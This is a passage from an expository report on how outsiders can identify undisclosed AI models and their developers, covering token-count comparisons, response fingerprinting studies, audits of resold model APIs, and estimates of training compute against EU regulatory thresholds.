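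The longer Chinese and English texts were also short, raising Ox Alpha's count by only about 95 tokens. Texts of several thousand tokens would have been a stricter test at little extra cost. Xi estimates that a whole audit takes around 100 requests and 10,000 prompt tokens, which would cost a few cents at GLM-5.3-Flash's list price.

In a separate run with 16 texts, Ox Alpha's count for one text was 105 and then 20 in identical requests, while the other models stayed at 30. The first count fits the pattern, because it is 75 more than 30, but the second does not. Xi excluded the text under a reasonable rule that discards any prompt for which the anonymous model's count is unstable. He suggests caching or a changed template as possible causes, but the cause remains unknown.

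In the behaviour checks, Ox Alpha handled images, video and reasoning settings as a GLM model would. Its answers about recent events were less helpful because they suggested an earlier knowledge cutoff. In a separate investigation using more than 600 requests, a developer called Shrey concluded from the same kind of evidence that Ox Alpha was the older GLM-5.

Xi's measurements of 23 August supported the conclusion that Zhipu had built the model and that it belonged to the GLM-5.3 line, but they did not identify the variant. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that Zhipu released the model's weights on 26 August and disclosed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The disclosure also ended a rival theory, mentioned in NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*, that the model came from Microsoft.

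Xi repeated the token-count test on 27 August, using both OpenRouter and Zhipu's own API, and the difference was still 75 on the four texts he could compare. Xi describes this check as four days after the disclosure, but according to the dates in his paper, it was one day after the disclosure and four days after the first measurements.

The identification was right about the developer but would have been misleading about size. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion and uses 18 billion. The two models have the same tokenizer but quite different architectures. An outsider who took the exact match with GLM-5.2 as evidence that Ox Alpha was equally large would have overestimated its total parameters by a factor of 2.3. Outsiders use parameter counts, among other things,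 to estimate training compute.

### How far one correct answer goes

Xi's paper is a single-author preprint, and Ox Alpha is the only case in which he followed the whole protocol before the developer came forward. This one success shows that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

Xi also didn't publish a prediction in advance. His evidence that he reached his conclusion before 26 August is a set of dated files in his own archive, so readers have to trust the dates. He acknowledges this and advises future auditors to first publish a cryptographic hash of their prediction, which is a short code computed from a file that would be different if the file were changed. The risk of backdating seems small because other developers were pointing to Zhipu that same week, but this also means Xi may have known the leading theory when he did the analysis.

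In the paper's largest sample, Xi compared the launch catalogue entries of ten earlier anonymous models, whose developers are now known, with the developers' official specifications. Seven matched exactly, two differed by about 0.1 per cent, one (Polaris Alpha) matched only in part, and none pointed to a different developer. These results do not give a success rate for identifying anonymous models.

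This shows that catalogue entries for anonymous models are usually accurate. It doesn't show that anyone could have identified the developers from those entries, because Xi already knew which developer to compare each model with. For most of the ten models, the platform's own record had partly disclosed the developer. He could include only models with a saved entry and a known developer, so models that stayed anonymous could not count against the method.

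Xi also changed the comparison rule. He first compared the old entries with models then on sale, and only one of seven matched exactly. When he switched to the specifications published at launch, five of seven matched, and he later added three more cases. The new rule makes more sense, but he adopted it after seeing the old one fail and has not tested it on a new set of models.

Big Pickle is a better test of the method because its developer has stayed anonymous since November 2025. Its context window of 200,000 tokens matches those of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 but not GLM-5.2's one million. On 24 August, Xi predicted with low to medium confidence that it belongs to the GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 family. He could not run the token-count test because OpenCode Zen, the service that offers the model, did not give him usable counts. The main evidence is therefore the context window, and 200,000 tokens is a common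 size that doesn't exclude developers outside the short list he considered.

Xi declined to name a developer for a model called Aurora because its 128,000-token window was too common. He made a tentative guess about another model, Owl, from similar evidence, and Owl's developer later confirmed that it was LongCat-2.0.

An outsider who regularly records a service's token counts could also notice when the provider replaces the model without changing its name. Xi simulated a provider that kept one model name but switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini. Before the switch, the provider's counts matched a GLM-5.3 reference on all five texts. Afterwards, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens. But the counts would not change if the new model had the same tokenizer and hidden text as the old one.

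### The held-out study

The strongest reason for caution comes from *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026), which used models set aside beforehand to test whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same named family, such as two sizes of Qwen.

Chen split 24 pairs of models from known families evenly between a development set and a held-out set. In half the pairs in each set, both models came from the same family. Chen sent each model 30 texts, including source code, emoji, web addresses and long repeated passages, and ran every pair three times, for a total of 4,320 requests.

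The score for a pair is the share of texts on which the difference between the two counts equals its most common value. If the counts differ by 12 on 27 of 30 texts, the score is 0.9. Xi's rule is stricter and rejects a pair if even one text deviates.

On the development set, pairs from the same family scored at least 0.79, and pairs from different families scored at most 0.53. Chen set the threshold between these scores, at 0.725, before testing the held-out pairs. The method did much worse on the held-out pairs.

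Coverage, the share of pairs on which the test could be run, was 50 per cent (6 of 12). Chen required usable counts in all three runs. Some services refused requests because the account had exceeded its rate limit. Gemini models often answered without reporting a prompt count, and for one pair OpenRouter had no service that fitted the account's data policy. Chen counted these cases as missing, not as mismatches, which is correct because a refused request is no evidence about a tokenizer.

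Sensitivity, the share of true matches that a test recognises, was also 50 per cent. Four of the six usable pairs were same-family pairs, and the test recognised two of them. It correctly rejected both pairs from different families. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval for sensitivity is wide, from 15 to 85 per cent. Across all 12 held-out pairs, the test gave four correct answers, two wrong ones and six non-answers.

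The two missed pairs were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and two dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. Undated versions of the same two DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 in the development set. Changes to the tokenizer, the hidden text or how requests are routed could each explain the drop, and Chen doesn't claim to know which did. The underlying problem is that companies choose family names for marketing and can keep a name while changing the tokenizer.

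Chen's result does not overturn the identification of Ox Alpha, because the test failed by missing true matches and the Ox Alpha argument relies on a match that the test found. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 were one of Chen's development pairs and scored a perfect 1.0 in all three runs, which independently supports the claim that they share a tokenizer. Chen's unrelated pairs are also consistent with Xi's near misses. In Chen's unrelated pairs, the two models' token counts differed by the same amount on 27 to 53 per cent of texts, so a few badly chosen prompts could easily make unrelated models look alike.

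The study makes token counts weaker evidence for ruling out a developer. If two DeepSeek V4 models fail to match each other, an anonymous model that fails to match one of them could still be from DeepSeek. Umur Ozkul correctly doubted that Hunter Alpha was a DeepSeek model, but he also had evidence from differences in architecture.

Both authors add a warning that applies to every result above: whoever runs a service can falsify the usage figures it reports.

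### Composer 2, a named product on an undisclosed base

The company that trained Ox Alpha also offered it. Other models may be offered by a company that didn't train them, because anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and sell it under a new name.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own model, without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by looking at the requests that Cursor's software sent, which contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The letters "rl" are a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a form of further training in which a model receives rewards for good results.

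The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that the connection came out after Kimi employees examined the model. The two accounts may describe separate discoveries, but the connection itself is not in dispute. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement of 20 March in which Moonshot's Kimi team congratulated Cursor and said it had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor's research team then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

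The decisive clue was an internal model name that Cursor exposed by mistake. VentureBeat reports that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection and that Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 too. If the name had been neutral, outsiders would have needed other evidence, and the token-count test would have been hard to apply. The test requires fixed hidden text, but according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model's prompt includes a system message, tool descriptions, information about recent files and earlier messages. Unless a tester could hold all of that constant, the difference in token counts from Kimi K2.5 would vary even if the tokenizers were identical.

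Benchmark scores would not have identified Kimi K2.5 as the base model either. The Decoder notes that Composer 2's results differ from Kimi K2.5's because of the further training.

Even if the token-count test had worked and Cursor had kept the original tokenizer, as companies usually do when they train an existing model further, the test would only have shown a match with the Kimi family. The tokenizer code is identical for Kimi K2-Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6, according to Docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, the documentation of a software library that handles these models. A tester could not have used the counts to tell the versions apart or to find out whether Moonshot or somebody else had done the latest training.

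Cursor's use of a Kimi base model matters for registration because, under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company becomes a provider itself if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, VentureBeat reports. The remaining three quarters would be about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. The Decoder gives the same fraction but applies it to pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, which would also put Cursor far above the threshold.

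A regulator who followed a tokenizer match to Moonshot would therefore have reached the wrong company. Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Whether Cursor had to notify the Commission about Composer 2 is a separate question, which depends partly on whether a model specialised in programming counts as general-purpose. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 could not help with taxes or write poems, although its base is a general model that also handles images and video. The answer also depends on whether total training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which Robinson's figure of a quarter cannot establish because it is only a proportion.

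## Identifying a model from its answers

Some services report no usable token counts, and any service could report false ones. An outsider can still study what the model writes. When people ask a model for a random number or the name of a poet, it tends to give the same few answers, which differ from model to model. A response fingerprint is a record of these answers, and an outsider can compare it with the fingerprints of known models.

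### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In verification, a tester checks whether a service runs the model it advertises. In family assignment, the tester looks for the known family, such as Qwen or GLM, that a model most resembles. In novelty detection, the tester decides whether anyone has recorded the model before.

Only novelty detection can reveal an undeclared model, because verification and family assignment can only return models or families that the tester already knows. Yet researchers have built most of their methods for verification. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes fingerprinting as a way to protect copyright, in which a company compares a suspicious model with its own to find out whether somebody copied it. This requires a known model to compare against, which somebody searching for an undeclared model doesn't have.

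### From one-word answers to a distance

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, fingerprinted 165 models on OpenRouter with a method that needs only one-word answers. It works in five steps:

1. Fix the questions. Bruckner used ten tasks, such as choosing a random number from 1 to 100, naming a favourite colour or flipping a coin. Asking each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic gave 40 questions.
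2. Ask each question many times. Most models received every question 30 times, at a setting that keeps the normal randomness in their answers.
3. Count the answers. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.
4. Measure how far apart two models' answers are on each question, and average the results.
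5. Choose a threshold. If the average distance is below it, the tester concludes that both sets of answers came from the same model.

The distance in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each answer for the two models, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all the answers that either model gave. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. For example, if one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time, M is 75 per cent for 42 and 25 per cent for 37, and the distance is about 0.31.

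To test the method, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. This gave 165 genuine pairs, in which both halves came from one model, and 27,060 impostor pairs, in which they came from different models. The median distance was 0.14 for genuine pairs and 0.46 for impostors.

The two groups overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. A strict one rejects some genuine pairs, and a loose one accepts some impostors. The equal error rate is the percentage of genuine pairs rejected at the threshold where the same percentage of impostors is accepted. It was 7.3 per cent for Bruckner's full set of questions.

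That is a good result for verification, where there is one claim to check, but it is less impressive for identifying an anonymous model. Each model had 164 possible impostors, and on average 7.3 per cent of them, or about 12, would fall under the threshold. An outsider who compared a codenamed model with all the references would have to hope that the closest match was the right one.

Answers also vary with the company that hosts a model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of impostor pairs. The paper overstates this result when it describes the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, since the other 95 per cent of impostor pairs were also further apart than that.

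### Assigning a model to a family

Bruckner tested family assignment by removing one model at a time and finding its nearest neighbour among the rest. The neighbour belonged to the right family for 59.5 per cent of 163 models. Always guessing Qwen, the largest family, with 30 models, would have been right for 18.4 per cent.

The method did best on well-represented families. It recognised 83 per cent of the GLM models and never put another model in that family. It recognised only one of the 17 models that Bruckner had labelled "other" because they came from assorted smaller developers. The low score is unsurprising because "other" isn't a real family, but it means the method is least informative about the developers that get the least attention.

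Bruckner also left out models available only on a free tier, and models with compulsory hidden reasoning because those models produce answers through a different process. Ox Alpha was free and users could not turn off its reasoning, so it would have failed both conditions. Other codenamed models are likely to have the same problem.

### Forty questions

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tried to name the exact model instead of its family. He collected answers from 94 models to 96 requests, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain", and asked each one eight times. Instead of measuring a distance, he calculated which of the 94 models was most likely to have given the new answers. Each model's score is:

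score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)]

The sum runs over the new answers. For each one, n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of answers recorded from the model for that question, and V is one plus the number of different answers recorded across all models. The added 0.1 keeps a model from being ruled out by one answer it has not given before.

Suppose an unknown model names "petrichor" as a smell. If model A said petrichor in six of its eight recorded answers and model B never did, then after adding 0.1 to each count, the answer is 61 times as probable under A as under B (6.1/0.1). Common answers barely affect the ranking, because most models give them.

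Parikh held back some of the answers and used them to test the method:

| Questions, one answer each | Right model | Right family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

In a blinded test, Parikh fetched answers from ten models on a different host, DeepInfra, under random codenames, and the method identified all ten. A random guess would be right 1.1 per cent of the time. With only ten models, the true success rate could be as low as 69 per cent. DeepInfra also supplies OpenRouter, so some of the reference answers may have come from the same servers.

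Hidden instructions make identification less accurate. For 14 models that answered 31 questions twice, accuracy was 98 per cent without instructions, 89 per cent with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86 per cent when the instructions gave the model an invented persona. Codenamed models may well have such instructions.

Parikh's 92.5 per cent applies when the collection already contains the right model. Bruckner's 59.5 per cent applies when the collection contains only the model's relatives, which is closer to the position of an outsider facing a new release. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Parikh's method is much better.

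### LLMmap and changing answers

Many of these papers compare their methods with LLMmap, a method from 2025. LLMmap sends a model eight chosen questions, uses a neural network to turn the replies into a list of numbers, and compares that list with those of known models. According to Parikh, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

Xi sent each of LLMmap's eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three replies were not all the same. Two models from one company are a small sample, and LLMmap may still work when the wording changes, because a classifier can look for features that stay the same. But the variation shows why Bruckner and Parikh count many short answers instead of relying on one long reply.

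The age of the reference collection is a bigger problem. LLMmap's published version covers 52 models, all from before July 2024, so it could not have identified either GLM model, however stable their replies were. Users can add newer models, but only ones they already know about.

LLMmap has also done worse in other researchers' tests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether methods could trace modified models to their sources. LLMmap ranked the right source first for 5 of 22 models and in the top three for 11. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gave models 18 different sets of instructions, such as those of a shopping assistant or a medical adviser. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the paper's own method. Both papers propose a competitor to LLMmap, so their comparisons may favour the new method.

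AdaptPrint gives each candidate model the first part of the unknown model's reply and measures how closely the candidate's continuation resembles the rest. It also asks the unknown model and the candidates the same follow-up question. The reply already reflects any hidden instructions, so every candidate starts from a similar position. When Li and colleagues let LLMmap and other competing methods use references collected under many different instructions, AdaptPrint's lead over the best of them shrank from 32.5 to 8.8 percentage points.

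### Audits of services that claim a known model

Researchers have used fingerprints most successfully to check services that resell well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one service).

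LLMmap, with an updated collection, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. It matched another three to the advertised model, but unusually loosely.

In seven of these 11 failures, the match was another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other four, it was a model from a different developer. For example, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like a small GLM model, and one sold as GPT-4o mini looked like a small Qwen model.

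Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own running known models. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. With a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain the 11 failures. However, their honest endpoints may have been easier to recognise than real services, which can add hidden instructions.

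A failed check is therefore good evidence that an endpoint behaves unlike the official model, but it doesn't establish which model is running or that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A passed check doesn't guarantee the same quality. All three services matched the right fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through these services, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API.

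Parikh found far fewer problems on OpenRouter, where 92 of 96 endpoints matched the advertised open model. The two results are compatible because, unlike shadow APIs, OpenRouter discloses which company handles each request.

His four exceptions show that a mismatch can have different causes. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, probably because of a setting, since three other Kimi K2.5 endpoints also looked like Kimi K2 when he turned their reasoning off. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick looked like Google's Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The other two mismatches, from a Mistral endpoint and a DeepSeek endpoint, remain unexplained.

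Even a proven substitution would not reveal an undeclared model here. The auditors were finding known models under the wrong names.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Parikh acknowledges that his method assigns an unseen model to its nearest relative, which is known as the open-set problem. Suppose an insurance company trains a large model from scratch and offers it under a codename. A tester who compares it with Parikh's 94 models will still get a top match, even though none of them is correct. If the top match is a Qwen model, the tester may report the new model as Qwen and send questions to Alibaba, which did not make it.

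In Bruckner's results, the fingerprint of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell firmly among Alibaba's Qwen models. Hunter Alpha was an early version of a model from the same Xiaomi line, so fingerprinting it might have replaced the mistaken theory that DeepSeek made it with an equally mistaken one that Alibaba did.

A method can avoid this only if it can return "none of these". AdaptPrint does so when the scores of the best and second-best candidates are too close. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications.

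That rule can wrongly reject or accept a match. If a known model has a near-identical sibling on the list, the gap may be small, and the method would reject the correct match. If an unknown model has exactly one close relative on the list, the gap may be large, and the method would accept that relative as the match.

Tests of novelty detection have given very different results. *CAPTA* (2026), which concerns models behind AI agents, removed 5 of 25 models from the reference collection. Its method recognised 89.9 per cent of the unknown cases as unknown and identified 94.7 per cent of the known ones, when set to reject about 5 per cent of known models by mistake. At that rate, a tester who checked 422 known models, the size of OpenRouter's catalogue in August 2026, would wrongly flag about 21. Detection was also easier when the collection held fewer known models, but a useful collection has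 to be large.

*Who Is Behind the Harness* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of about 80 per cent for coding agents. This measure combines recognising known models with rejecting unknown ones. The unknown models all came from families already in the collection. A model from a new developer might be easier to spot as unknown because it has no close relative there, or harder because the researchers tuned the method on familiar families.

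*FLIPS* (2026) reports the weakest result. Its method flagged only 41.1 per cent of the unseen cases, and only 22.9 per cent of its flags were correct. The task was harder because the researchers counted the same model with different hidden instructions as a different target. Parikh quotes a much higher open-set figure for the same method, 90 per cent, which may come from another version of the paper or another measure.

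Even a correct "none of these" result only shows that the model is missing from the tester's collection. The model could be an old one that nobody sampled, a modified version of a known one, or a new one that its developer has already declared. The result also doesn't reveal the model's size, so an outsider needs other evidence for that, such as how many obscure facts the model can recall. The approach also requires access to the model, which outsiders don't have if a company uses it only internally.

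### Why a model can resemble a rival

A close match can mislead even when the collection is complete, because developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a competitor's model. This makes the new model more likely to use the same words, so it can pick up the other model's habitual choices of number, colour or phrase without containing any of its parameters. The same can happen by accident, since training data from the web includes text that popular models wrote.

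The fingerprint studies don't measure how strong this effect is. The closest evidence is about similar training data in general. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and a modified version of it.

Further training can also hide a real relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that its fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

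The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner found that the model's fingerprint was as close to that of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, as two halves of one model's answers usually are. Parikh independently found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbours. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, although it did name GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra X5's successor.

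The simplest explanation is that Palmyra X5 is a modified Qwen model, but training on Qwen's answers or on similar data could also make the two models alike. If the model is large enough, who must notify the European Commission depends on which explanation is correct, because of the one-third rule for modified models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues have a stronger test of whether one model descends from another. A model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspected copy predicts a developer's training examples better the later they came in that developer's shuffled sequence, coincidence is very unlikely. The test gave clear results for all but six of more than 40 modified models. But it requires the original training sequence, which developers rarely publish, so most outsiders can't use it.

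Anyone who controls a service can also imitate another model's fingerprint, so even a very close match isn't proof of identity.

### Asking the model who it is

A model has no direct way of checking who made it. It answers from its training data and any instructions the service has added, and both can be wrong. Web text may associate AI assistants with a famous product, and a model trained on a rival's answers may repeat the rival's name. A developer can also instruct a model to give only its codename.

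Xi reports that GLM models running on users' own computers have identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model. When he questioned GLM-5.3-Flash, it named its family correctly but gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about a tenth of the true figure. The unexplained DeepSeek endpoint in Parikh's audit named DeepSeek in its replies, but its visible reasoning mentioned an instruction describing it as a Google model.

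A model's answer about its identity is more useful when it contradicts the service's label and other evidence supports the answer. The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick said it was Gemma 4 in two of three attempts, consistent with its fingerprint and token counts, while two other Maverick endpoints always named Llama and Meta. Parikh sent his findings to the provider, which replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts on 15 October 2026, and five days later the endpoint was no longer listed.

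## Estimating training compute from papers and from the model

Identifying the developer answers only part of the legal question, because the EU and New York both set their thresholds in training compute. Token counts and response fingerprints don't show how much compute was used to train a model. If the developer publishes a few key figures, an outsider can calculate it in one line of arithmetic. Otherwise, the outsider has to start from the model's apparent size, which is rarely enough to show whether the model is above a threshold.

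### Two ways to count operations

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. One counts tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For each token, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

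D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, going through it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion tokens. Using the size of the dataset instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The annex uses the total number of parameters for P and gives the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters, because the idle experts perform no operations.

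The other method counts chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers seldom publish their utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training on Nvidia's H800 chips. Using 50 per cent instead of 15 more than triples the estimate.

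### DeepSeek-V3, worked both ways

DeepSeek published nearly all the figures that both methods need. According to DeepSeek (2024), its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. Counting tokens gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is about a third of the EU threshold when only active parameters are counted. With the total parameter count, the same formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. An outsider who used the annex's formula without noticing that it is for dense models would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was well over the threshold.

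DeepSeek also reported using 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 for less precise 8-bit numbers. If the chips had never been idle, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit speed or 1.5 × 10^25 at the 8-bit speed.

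The token method's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is 33 per cent of the 16-bit figure and 22 per cent of the 8-bit figure. The 8-bit comparison is fairer, because DeepSeek trained mainly with 8-bit numbers and the Commission counts operations of any precision equally. Both percentages fall within the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23 per cent instead of 22 because it leaves out the hours DeepSeek spent after pre-training.

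To reach 10^25 FLOP at the 8-bit speed, the chips would have needed a utilisation of 66 per cent, which is higher than even the Commission assumes. So if the reported hours are right, DeepSeek-V3 was almost certainly below the threshold. (It is also old enough to fall under the transitional rules.)

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek supplied the inputs to both. Nobody outside DeepSeek measured the utilisation, which is just the value that makes the two results match. The comparison shows only that the published figures are consistent with each other and with how such chips normally perform. For DeepSeek to have passed 10^25, it would have to have processed about 45 trillion tokens and understated both its tokens and its chip-hours by a factor of three.

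Some people doubted DeepSeek's reported figures when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the hours and argued that they were, if anything, high for a model of this kind. Outsiders can check the parameter count because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch multiplied the dimensions in the configuration file and got 653 billion parameters in the experts alone, which fits the reported total of 671 billion. Outsiders can't check the number of training tokens this way.

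Part of the suspicion came from DeepSeek-V3's quality. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute but did significantly worse on benchmarks, a difference Epoch attributes to DeepSeek's better algorithms. An outsider who estimated DeepSeek-V3's compute from its benchmark scores would therefore have guessed too high.

### What the EU counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count the cumulative compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex lists some cases:

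| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public can access | No |
| Training older models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | Yes |
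| Training a parent model whose answers the new model learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

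Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, so the compute it uses counts as training compute. The model also generates large numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, and the compute used to generate them presumably counts too, since the answers contribute to the model's capabilities and are not public.

A provider may use any method it likes, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25. An outsider whose estimate is only slightly above the threshold therefore has little basis for an accusation. Providers also have to document the computational resources they used, and the AI Office can request this documentation but outsiders can't.

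The rules on distillation can leave a lot of compute uncounted. Suppose a company trains a very large model with 10^26 FLOP, never sells it, and uses it to write training material for a small model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The company must count the compute used to write the material towards the small model's total, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the large one. The small model could stay under the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it. Whether the company must notify the Commission of the large model depends on how the law treats internal use.

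DeepSeek-V3 is a mild example, since its developers distilled reasoning skills from R1 into it during the last stage of training. Under these rules, DeepSeek would count the compute used to generate R1's answers but not the compute used to train R1.

### How undisclosed training could change the answer

DeepSeek-V3 was about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. Generating synthetic data could in principle fill that gap, but a model of its size would have to write about 91 trillion tokens, six times as many as it trained on. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter because there is no error to correct, as there is in training. DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, roughly doubles the computation for answers of around 4,000 tokens, which reduces the figure to 45 trillion. A model with ten times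 as many active parameters would need to write about nine trillion tokens, even without the extra attention computation.

Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from outside, as R1 shows. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, and its paper did not state the compute. Epoch AI estimated it for the main phase from the following figures:

- about 8,000 training steps, read from charts in the paper
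- 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, borrowed from an earlier DeepSeek paper
- about 4,000 tokens per answer
- eight operations per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters

This comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the pre-training compute. Epoch warned that the borrowed figures were the largest source of uncertainty and that the true value could easily be half as large.

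DeepSeek later disclosed its chip-hours. *DeepSeek R1*, a third-party summary, gives 101,000 H800 hours for this phase. Even running constantly at their 8-bit peak, the chips could have performed only 5.5 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than Epoch's estimate of 6 × 10^23. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At those rates, the phase took between 3 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Epoch's estimate was 5 to 22 times too high, although it was careful and based on an unusually informative paper. R1's legal position is the same either way, since the total is far below 10^25.

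The same error would matter more today, because reinforcement learning has become a larger share of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. It cites one estimate that reasoning training could then grow tenfold every four months.

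If a company kept DeepSeek-V3's pre-training unchanged, started with reinforcement learning at 1 per cent of the pre-training compute and increased it at this rate for each new version, the model's total training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine months. An outsider who used only the pre-training figures in the company's papers would still estimate 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year. Still, if a recent paper describes only pre-training, the token method gives a minimum for total training compute.

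### Estimating size from obscure facts

Some developers publish neither parameter counts nor training tokens. Outsiders can still try to infer the number of parameters from the model's answers.

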